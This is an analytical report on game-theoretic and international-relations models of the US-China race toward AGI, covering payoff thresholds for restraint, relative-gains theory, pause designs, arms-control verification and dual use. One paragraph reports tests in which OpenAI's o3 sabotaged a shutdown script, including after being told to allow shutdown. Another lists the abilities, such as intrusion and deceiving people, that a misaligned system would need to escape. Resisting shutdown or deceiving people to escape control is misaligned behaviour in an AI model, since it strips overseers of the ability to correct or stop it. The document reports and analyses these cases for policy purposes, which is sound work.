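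In the models described so far, two states can choose not to build the technology. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) removes that option. In its model, exactly one of two countries will certainly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses only whether to proceed at a normal pace or to speed up by neglecting safety.

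The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because the second country can adopt the technology later. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse and war as well as loss of control.

A country that speeds up against a cautious rival raises its chance of being first from ½ to 1 − x. This gain is worth (½ − x)(A − B), but speeding up also brings a loss of c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, mutual caution and a mutual race are both stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent, the gain is 2. With a shared loss of 1, both countries race. With a shared loss of 4, both can hold to the slower pace if each is at least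 50 percent confident that the other will.

The RAND model's algebra is almost the same as the LessWrong post's, because both weigh a private gain against a shared danger, but the agreements they allow are very different. The best outcome available in the RAND model is a slower race that one country still loses. An agreement to slow down would leave both countries free to build AGI, so it is closer to a safety measure than to a capability limit, although each would give up some speed. Second place is tolerable in this model, which makes caution easier to accept. The cost c comes only from haste, and neither country can decide to stop, so they could do nothing if AGI was likely to escape even from careful developers.

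Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it does, both benefit from ordinary AI progress. Cooperation can then survive even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as caution yields enough more than haste while they wait. Suppose that speeding up would bring a net gain of 1 if AGI arrived in this round. If there is a 90 percent chance that it won't arrive, caution has to yield only 0.11 more than haste in a round without AGI. The required advantage rises to 1 if that chance is 50 percent, and to 9 if it is 10 percent.

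If a rival cheats by speeding up, a country in a repeated game can also punish it by speeding up for good. A similar threat helped the American and Soviet navies keep to their rules, but they could expect to go on meeting at sea indefinitely. AGI would end the game, so the threat of punishment would weaken as AGI came closer, and an agreement that had held for years might fail when it mattered most.

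Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a single round in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding AGI-based "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time.

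A small yearly risk can add up to a large one in this way. If, for illustration, each year of racing carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the total would pass 10 percent in the sixth year. Two governments with good reason to race for a year or two might therefore have good reason to stop if they expected the race to last a decade. However, the accumulating dangers in Root's model include misuse and the spread of the technology as well as misalignment, and the model could support cooperation only on nonproliferation. Washington and Beijing could work together to keep AGI away from everyone else without limiting their own programmes.

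The least hopeful model, in Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, covers a race that has already begun, in which each side decides when to deploy its system. A side that waits will be dominated if its rival's system works and ruined if it doesn't. Since a catastrophe would ruin both sides whoever caused it, the danger counts equally against deploying and waiting, and so cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't slow either side down. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to be worse off as a result.

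The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong model. If its rival builds, a state gains (1 − q)W by building too, regardless of D. The two models differ on whether a state can still expect its rival to hold back. Tan assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, and says Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because they describe the choice before a race begins. If Tan is right, governments would have to reach an agreement before the race starts, because evidence of danger that emerged later would not change their behaviour.

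Tan predicts that a serious but survivable AI disaster would not slow a race. That seems too strong, because such a disaster could raise both governments' estimates of the risk at the same time. Each could then be willing to stop with less confidence that the other would stop too, and if each still saw some chance of that, the chance could be high enough.

One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to share the prize. If the winner kept only half of its gain and the loser lost only half as much, the threshold in the LessWrong example would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent. But a state with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and the loser could not enforce it.

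### If building the system is the same as using it

Hunter Ash, another writer whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, objects to the whole comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to build weapons and keep them in reserve. Neither attacks, because the other would retaliate. Ash argues that if the people who worry about AI are right, a superintelligence cannot be held in reserve, because making it and "firing" it "are the same action".

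A state that kept an agreement not to build superintelligence would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built one and managed to control it. The honest state would have lost, with no time to build its own. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

Ash is right that retaliation would fail, but restraint in the post's model does not depend on retaliation. The builder holds back because its own machine might destroy it, a danger that exists even if the rival has no weapons. If building the machine is the same act as using it, the builder cannot avoid the danger by keeping the machine in reserve. A risk below 50 percent can be enough to deter the builder if catastrophe would be worse than victory would be good.

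The atomic bomb once seemed to endanger its builders in a similar way. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated that the probability was small. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If the calculations had shown a large risk, both sides would have had a strong reason not to test, even without a threat of retaliation.

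This reply only partly answers Ash's worry. A rival that put the risk at 2 percent would not hold back because its opponent put it at 30 percent, and it might build in secret. To deter such a rival, a state would have to be able to act before the system was finished, which is the purpose of the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could work for long, because developers will eventually not need huge data centres, which are the obvious targets. Even before then, the most advanced projects might become so well defended, partly by AI, that cyberattacks would fail. That would leave only missiles, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was hiding a project there. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint,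 assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

A state that could reliably stop a rival's secret project would need less trust to hold back, because a rival that cheated would be less likely to finish. But it would have to watch the rival's laboratories closely and be ready to attack them, and both would be more dangerous between enemies than between states on good terms.

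## Relative gains: when a rival's advantage outweighs a common danger

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that each state cares only about what happens to itself. Such a state would welcome any deal that left it safer or richer. Many scholars of international relations think governments also care how much their rivals gain, so a government might reject a deal that benefits it if a rival would benefit more.

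When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model in January 2025, President Trump said it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Brundage and Werner recall that he also said Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's efficiency. That benefit was an absolute gain, because Americans would enjoy it however much China gained. The alarm was about relative gains, since China had narrowed the American lead in AI.

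Realists explain world politics by states' struggle for security. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern realist theorist, thought that fear of a rival's advantage usually outweighs the appeal of shared gains. In a 1979 passage that The Open University quotes, he wrote that "a state worries about a division of possible gains that may favour others". With no government above them, states have to consider how a partner will use any new strength. Two states may therefore turn down a deal that would make both much better off.

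Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that cheating is only one of the obstacles to cooperation between states. A state that fully expects its partner to keep a bargain may still refuse it because the partner would gain more. Grieco was answering scholars who believed that international institutions could help states cooperate, mainly by exposing and punishing cheats.

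Grieco put this into a formula. If V is a state's own payoff and R is its partner's, the state's satisfaction is

U = V − k(R − V)

The number k measures how much the state cares about the gap. Suppose the United States and China could pool some AI research, and this would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 0, the United States values the deal at 3. If k is 1, it subtracts the gap of 2 and values the deal at 1. If k is 2, it values the deal at −1 and refuses, even though it would have gained 3 from the research. China could make the deal acceptable by handing over 1 of its 5, which would leave both with 4 and no gap. But some gains, such as a lead in military technology, are hard to divide.

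### When states mind the gap

The political scientist Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that Grieco's argument works best in a world of two states. Suppose there are ten equal states and only two, the United States and China, pool their research. The United States falls 2 behind China but moves 3 ahead of each of the other eight. A state that refused every unequal bargain would soon trail the states that accepted them. Snidal also found that concern for relative gains does much less harm to cooperation when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. If both states already have good reason to hold back, a mild concern for relative gains will not make them stop.

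The first part of this reply is not very reassuring about AI, because the race for the most advanced systems is mainly between two countries, and Snidal accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two. Adding more countries might even make restraint harder. A research project listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, starts from the claim that Snidal's result fails for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. The project supports this only with a master's dissertation, but the claim makes sense for AI. If the United States and China halted their most advanced projects, every other country would be safer without giving anything up and could use the time to catch up.

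Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) argues that states worry about a rival gaining more because of the constraints they face. Earlier writers had treated this worry as a preference. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, explains the idea by comparing states with firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopoly or one of a thousand competitors. It behaves differently in the two markets because its situation differs.

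The most important constraint in Powell's model is how much a state would lose by using force. If the losses are small enough for war to be worthwhile, a partner that gains more now may attack later, so even a state that cares only about its own welfare has to consider how much more its partner gains. If war would ruin both sides, the partner can do little with its advantage, and the state can accept the smaller share. On this view, k rises when an advantage can be turned into force and falls when it cannot, so it is not a fixed part of a government's character.

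Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in a joint article (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realists' point, and that Powell, though constructive, had left out other reasons for states to care about a partner's larger gains. For example, a state might worry that a stronger partner would drive harder bargains over trade, even if it never threatened war. That is a fair objection, but a country would hardly risk extinction for better terms of trade. If anything could make a government run that risk, it would be the fear of conquest or the hope of supremacy, and Powell's model covers both.

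### How concern for rank changes the threshold for restraint

In the LessWrong model, if victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −9, a state has a reason not to build a superintelligence only when the chance of losing control of it exceeds 10 percent. The figures below are this report's own calculation, which applies Grieco's formula to the post's payoffs.

A state that wins the race gets 1 and its rival gets −1. The gap is 2 in the winner's favour, so the winner's satisfaction is 1 + 2k and the loser's is −(1 + 2k). If AI escapes control, both states get −9. There is then no gap between them, and each state's satisfaction is −9 whatever the value of k. Concern for rank therefore multiplies the stakes of winning and losing by 1 + 2k and leaves the shared catastrophe as it was. Holding back against a restrained rival is better only when

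q > (1 + 2k)W / ((1 + 2k)W + D)

where q is the risk of losing control, W the value of victory and D the harm of catastrophe.

| Concern for the gap (k) | Satisfaction from winning | Risk above which restraint can pay | Confidence in the rival needed at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 5 | 36% | 56% |
| 4 | 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 21 | 70% | No level is enough |

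At a risk of 20 percent, a state with no concern for rank would expect to lose 1 by building alone. If k were 1, the same state would expect to gain 0.6, so it could believe everything safety researchers told it about the danger and still build. An agreement also needs both sides. If the risk were 30 percent and k were 1 in Washington and 4 in Beijing, only Washington would have a reason to hold back.

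Nobody can measure k. In the extreme case, a state that cared only about the gap between its payoff and its rival's would give a shared catastrophe no weight, because a catastrophe would leave the two sides equal. It would build AI at any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. No sane government thinks like this, and Grieco's formula does not imply it, because a state in the formula always cares about its own payoff too.

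Concern for rank would matter much less if the catastrophe fell mainly on the country that caused it. Suppose that an accident did 9 units of damage to the builder and only 1 to its rival. With k at 1, the builder would count this as a loss of 17, because it would also have fallen behind. The threshold would then be 15 percent instead of 25. With k at 4, it would be 18 percent instead of 50. A government preoccupied with rank therefore fears an accident at home more than an equally bad one that ruins everybody. This is a problem for the idea that AI is an exception to Gray's rule, because that idea relies on the danger being shared.

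The formula may exaggerate the problem, because it assumes that a state likes being ahead as much as it dislikes being behind. Grieco described states as more defensive, calling them "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities" in another passage quoted by The Open University. If a state minded falling behind but took no pleasure in leading, victory would still be worth only 1 to it, and the threshold would stay at 10 percent. But it would need more confidence in its rival. At a risk of 20 percent, with k at 1, the confidence required would rise from 44 to 62 percent. A government that wanted to lead, as Trachtenberg believes China does, would therefore be harder to bring into an agreement than one that only feared falling behind.

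### Whether a lead in AI could be turned into power

In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that states alert enough to take the safety risk seriously would also realise that "international economic and military predominance is at stake". His argument challenges the hope, common among people who want an agreement, that governments will become more willing to sign one as they learn more about AI. He expected any treaty to be unstable because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. He added that climate treaties had a poor record, even though he thought climate was a far easier problem.

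In the model's terms, Aschenbrenner expects k and the value of victory to rise along with the perceived risk. Suppose a government raised its estimate of the risk from 5 to 20 percent but also came to see how much power was at stake, so that its k rose from 0 to 1. Racing would be right both before and after, because the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent.

By Powell's reasoning, how much relative gains matter here depends on whether a state could use a lead in AI against a rival that has nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that it mostly could not, and he means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as less capable systems. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND.

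Fearon notes that before 1945 a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the stronger side could usually impose its will. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement. Nuclear-armed North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it, and America's enormous superiority in weapons has not persuaded the Kim family to give up its own. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

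An AI could undo this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about such a first strike, imagining an AI that could find every submarine in the ocean. Fearon replies that the attacker would also have to destroy the submarines all at the same moment, together with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence could not reliably calculate the chance of success. The rival could also build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or, as a colleague suggested to Fearon, put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

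A perfect missile shield would not solve the attacker's problem, because missiles are not the only way to deliver a bomb. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a desperate government might do the same with small nuclear devices.

Fearon concedes that better targeting and cyberattacks could help a country seize territory that mattered less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that if one side could suddenly blind the other's forces while protecting its own, it might win a conventional campaign before the other adapted. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he regards that as fanciful. These exceptions matter because Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. But the gains would be far smaller than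 world supremacy, and few governments would knowingly risk their own survival for them.

If Fearon is right, a lead in AI is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposes and each side has less reason to care about the gap, so both W and k fall in the model. If victory were worth a quarter as much and k were 0, the threshold would be under 3 percent. If Aschenbrenner is right, it could be 25 or 50 percent. A 10 percent risk would then be more than enough to justify mutual restraint on Fearon's assumptions, but not enough on Aschenbrenner's. They could therefore agree about the danger of misalignment and still disagree about whether rivals could act on it.

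Fearon's doubts that a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state for its owner apply less strongly to the danger of an AI catastrophe, because disarming a nuclear power without suffering retaliation is much harder than doing enormous damage. Fearon takes no view on whether AI will escape control, but his greatest worries include individuals who might use AI to design and release a deadly pathogen. An uncontrolled AI might manage that too, and it would have no cities to lose in retaliation. AI could therefore be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being precise and reliable enough to give its owner a safe victory. That combination would be the most favourable to an agreement, because the danger would be large and the potential military advantage small.

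Fearon also argues that even if he has underestimated AI, and a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing for it would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Katzke and Futerman warn of a coup in the winning country for the same reason. But the people who expect to control the system may not share this worry, and they may also be the ones who decide whether to build it.

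Governments will act on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. In other chapters of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible, and Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Leaders who shared Aschenbrenner's view would behave as he predicts. But beliefs are easier to change than technology. Generals on both sides could study the limits of AI in nuclear war, and if they agreed that neither side could disarm the other, restraint would be easier even if political relations did not improve.

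### Why a pause is not neutral

The LessWrong model gives both states a payoff of 0 if neither builds, as though a pause would leave them equal, but one of them would be ahead when the pause began. Brundage and Werner wrote in 2025 that China usually matched the best American systems after some months, and that the gap had been shrinking.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI. If both countries freeze development where it is, the United States keeps that lead for as long as the freeze lasts, and China has promised not to overtake it. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling above what either country has built, the United States reaches the ceiling first and has to wait while China catches up. The leader would therefore prefer a freeze and the follower a ceiling, even if both were equally afraid of misaligned AI.

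Suppose that in the model a freeze is worth 0.2 to the leader and −0.2 to the follower, and k is 1 for both. The leader would have a reason to keep the freeze if it put the risk of catastrophe above 20 percent, but the follower would need to put it above 30 percent. Under a ceiling that made them equal, both thresholds would be 25 percent. At a risk of 27 percent, the two could agree on the equal ceiling but not on a freeze, so a leader that insisted on keeping its advantage might lose the agreement.

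*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that disputes over anything worth fighting for are always about how to divide it, so one side can get a better deal only at the other's expense. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed in 1962. This suited China and left India with less than it wanted. Some goodwill followed, but it did not change who held the land. A freeze on AI would similarly require the weaker side to accept the stronger side's lead.

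The comparison between an AI pause and a border agreement is incomplete, because a border agreement does not save both countries from extinction. A pause would bring survival, which the two sides could not divide, but they would still have to agree on how they rank against each other. Fear of a common catastrophe gives them a reason to agree on a ranking, but it does not determine which one. The naval powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when they agreed that Britain and the United States could each have five tons of battleship for every three of Japan's. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

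It would also be hard to prevent either country from gaining an advantage during a pause, because companies could go on improving chips and building power stations. Whichever country did this faster would resume AI development in a stronger position. The United States has better chips, but according to Brundage and Werner, China can build very large data centres and their power supply much more quickly. A short pause might therefore suit Washington and a long one Beijing. Neither government could be sure which side a pause would favour, and each would probably plan for the outcome it feared.

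### Beijing's suspicion of containment

Some Chinese officials suspect that the Americans talk about safety to hold China back. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI must remain under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". The suspicion has some basis, since Washington has used national security to justify blacklists and export controls. A freeze that kept the United States ahead would have much the same effect as those controls, whatever its purpose.

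Thorbecke proposes a less demanding step, in which the two governments would tell each other what they fear from AI and what they are doing about it, so that neither could use ignorance of the other as an excuse to race. They would keep these talks separate from those on tariffs and chips. This could work for safety measures, which hardly affect who is ahead. It would be much less useful for a capability limit, because the two sides would also be bargaining over who is ahead. Keeping chips out of the talks would also rule out the most obvious compensation Washington could offer China for agreeing to stay behind.

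Brundage and Werner suggest the United States should assure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. They fear that a frightened Chinese government might cut corners on safety, hasten an invasion of Taiwan or put its AI effort behind a single national champion. Words alone would probably not persuade Beijing, but Washington could also pay for work that helps everyone, such as fixing security flaws in widely shared software. They also think the Trump administration's weaker attachment to a liberal world order might make a narrow deal easier, because it removes an old source of friction. If they are right, some reassurance is possible without rapprochement, though it might look much like the early steps of a rapprochement.

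### The American suspicion of Chinese cheating

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) accuse Beijing of what Beijing suspects Washington of doing, which is using AI arms control to gain an advantage over its rival. They argue that China intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that because China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

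The second reason is plausible but proves little about China's sincerity. A country that was behind would favour a slowdown whether it wanted to catch up or feared losing control of AI, and it might well have both motives. Governments commonly seek some advantage from arms control, and the other side can still benefit. The Americans could test China's motives by offering a limit that gave neither side an advantage over the other and seeing whether Beijing would accept serious checks on its own laboratories.

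The charge of cheating is more serious. Dodge and Hochberg support it with China's record on trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms treaties. Those states risked little more than a penalty by cheating, but a government that secretly built a misaligned superintelligence could destroy itself. Above the threshold, that risk is reason enough not to cheat on a partner that complies.

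This reply works only if Beijing believes the risk is above its own threshold. A 20 percent risk would make cheating on a faithful partner foolish for a state with no concern for rank but worthwhile for one with k = 1. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence suggests that China pursues its own advantage, but it doesn't show how much danger China would accept to get ahead. China's conduct over the ozone treaties is mildly encouraging, since emissions of a banned chemical fell after Beijing cracked down, but such chemicals offered no way to dominate a rival.

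The German case also supports a lesson about enforcement, separate from the one about trusting dictators. As Dodge and Hochberg say themselves, the other powers knew about Germany's violations and did nothing because they lacked the will to enforce the treaty. Better inspections would not have helped. An AI agreement would likewise need governments willing to act on what their inspectors told them, and public fear of a catastrophe that threatened their own citizens might make them more willing than they were in the 1930s.

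Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger of losing control. They describe tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got round the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI models are developing, in lay terms, "a mind of their own" and that controlling the spread of the most advanced ones is incredibly important. Yet they want the United States to move as fast as possible. They give no estimate of the risk, so it is unclear whether they think it is small or that Chinese supremacy would be worse. Their article still fits Aschenbrenner's prediction, because they take both the danger and the prize seriously and choose to race.

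They recommend that Washington and its allies deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and skilled workers rather than pursue a treaty. They cite estimates that Western control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they admit that enforcement has gaps. A Reuters review of public tender documents found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Brundage and Werner think that export controls have slowed China but only delayed its development of very powerful AI. Scarcity has also pushed Chinese researchers to do more with the chips they have.

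Denial has an advantage over a treaty because it does not depend on China keeping its word. But it would confirm Beijing's belief that the Americans want to keep China down, which would make a later agreement harder. If the controls preserved a lead of several years, the United States could use that time to slow down and work on alignment without being overtaken. Dodge and Hochberg would instead use the lead to go faster, which would increase the danger of losing control of AI.

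## Dual use: when the dangerous system is also the militarily useful one

Even if two governments did not care which of them was ahead in AI, they would still have to decide what an agreement should forbid. The Montreal Protocol listed the chemicals it limited, and armed forces had little use for most of them. Negotiators would find it much harder to single out dangerous AI, because one advanced model can do many different jobs.

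A developer trains such a model on enormous amounts of text and code, then trains it further to solve problems and carry out long tasks. The resulting skills have no fixed purpose, and a user can switch from one job to another by typing a different instruction. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or an intelligence agency exploit it. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket chain can also plan an army's ammunition supply, and one that helps chemists design drugs may also help them design poisons.

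The abilities that would make loss of control possible are especially useful to armed forces. To escape from a laboratory, a misaligned system would have to break into other computers, work for long periods without supervision, deceive people and change its plans when blocked. An obedient system with the same abilities would be very good at cyber operations. A limit that kept AI too weak to escape would also keep it too weak for some of the work that militaries and intelligence agencies most want from it.

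Premise 5, that rivals can restrain the dangerous systems without giving up military strength they need, partly holds, because a program that guides a missile or picks out tanks in photographs cannot escape human control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman suggest leaving specialised systems such as autonomous drones to separate agreements. A government that accepted a limit on general-purpose AI could then keep its specialised weapons, but would give up the prospect of a system that could plan and run a whole military campaign. That loss would be bearable if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would blunt any advantage from superintelligence, but enormous if Aschenbrenner is right.

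### What inspectors would see

Even if two governments agreed on what to forbid, each would have to check that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that checking is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing not to arm against each other. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government can remove this fear by letting inspectors in. With enough access, inspectors would spot cheating at once, so it would not matter whether the inspected government was honest or ambitious. If that were the whole problem, enemies could always use inspection in place of trust, and Gray's paradox would be wrong.

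Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show them how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their side would rather attack or build up its own weapons than comply.

Coe and Vaynman work out how much inspection it takes to deter cheating. Suppose that a state is tempted to build a forbidden weapon in secret. In each period its effort succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns of the weapon. If the effort does not succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. The agreement saves the two sides S compared with the conflict that would follow its collapse, and the other side can offer the state up to that amount for complying. The weapon would leave the state G better off than the conflict would, and each attempt to build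 it costs k. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what the state can expect to lose from being caught cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain by trying. For example, if S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the other side must be able to detect it 44 percent of the time. With a 15 percent chance of success, the required detection rate rises to 76 percent. Weapons need closer inspection if a state could build them quickly or if they would greatly change the balance of power, and both could be true of superintelligence.

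The model leaves out misalignment, but it can be added. Suppose the gain of 60 comes from a state having 80 with the weapon and 20 in a conflict, and that it would have nothing if the weapon escaped its control. If the state puts the risk of escape at 20 percent, the detection rate needed in the first example falls from 44 to 27 percent. If it puts the risk at 50 percent, it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Fear of misaligned AI can therefore replace some inspection, but only if the state that might cheat has that fear.

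The other half of the problem is how much inspection a state can safely allow. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Washington took this as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Even with no weapons to hide, Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspections. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have learned how to get past that security.

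Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have verified such limits, and British ministers feared that inspections would expose their country's military weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". One worry was that France, a friendly country, would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

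In the early 1980s, American negotiators wanted the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, until their own government realised it could not accept the same rule for American factories. For the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the two sides settled on narrower inspections. A sensor at a factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type while revealing little about other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

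Coe and Vaynman count the missile treaty as a success for their theory, but relations were improving at the same time, and Moscow may have found inspection safer partly because it feared an American attack less. The Iraqi case raises the same doubt. What inspectors learn is dangerous only if their government might use it, so inspection is riskier between enemies than between states on good terms. Hostility therefore still hinders arms control, though not in the way Gray described, and a clever sensor can sometimes avoid this problem.

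Vaynman's later book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control between adversaries possible. Hostile states might then have an opening for agreement without first improving relations.

### Which dual-use technologies states have managed to limit

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. To find an explanation, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote a chapter on AI for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, studied two dozen technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it (integration).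 Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access gives away more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. States reached limits with few difficulties over inspection. | Warships, aircraft and tanks. States relied on spying or on restricted inspections. |
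| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, and satellites since about 1970. States reached almost no limits that they could verify. |

Nuclear technology has few uses, which makes inspections easier to accept. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because Moscow would have less reason to attack a country it knew was not building a bomb.

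Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, the Soviet Union launched satellites and planned to launch warheads with the same rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and stood at well-known launch sites. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the later agreements, while Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the change in the rockets. Both probably helped.

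By contrast, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach to wreck it, so Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Washington refused but could not think of a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. It also feared that inspections would expose its most sensitive satellites.

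These failures count against the claim that arms control follows better relations. The first talks were already in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the last ones failed while the same two governments were abolishing their medium-range missiles, so better relations were evidently not enough. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Reagan administration also wanted to keep its options open for missile defences in space. But if Vaynman and Volpe are right, better relations between Washington and Beijing might still not make arms control for AI possible.

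### Advanced AI in the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military uses are hard to recognise. Their 2025 chapter puts AI firmly in this category. An inspector might have to see an AI system's code, training data and how its owner uses it to find out what it is for, and this could reveal both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants.

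They also expect AI to push other weapons into the dead zone. A warship needs cabins and life support for its crew, which helps outsiders recognise it. If AI can sail the ship, a navy could put missile launchers on what looks like an ordinary cargo vessel. Armed forces had already turned commercial drones into weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, rather than limit AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or require them to explain their decisions. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

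The cartel might make ordinary arms control easier, but it would do little about misalignment, because a system that escapes from a company is as dangerous as one that escapes from an army. A government could also hide a military system by leaving out the watermark, so the cartel would need audits, which bring back the problem of secrets. One of Vaynman and Volpe's conditions for their scheme to work is that being first to advanced AI must not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries, but the people who most fear superintelligence think it might.

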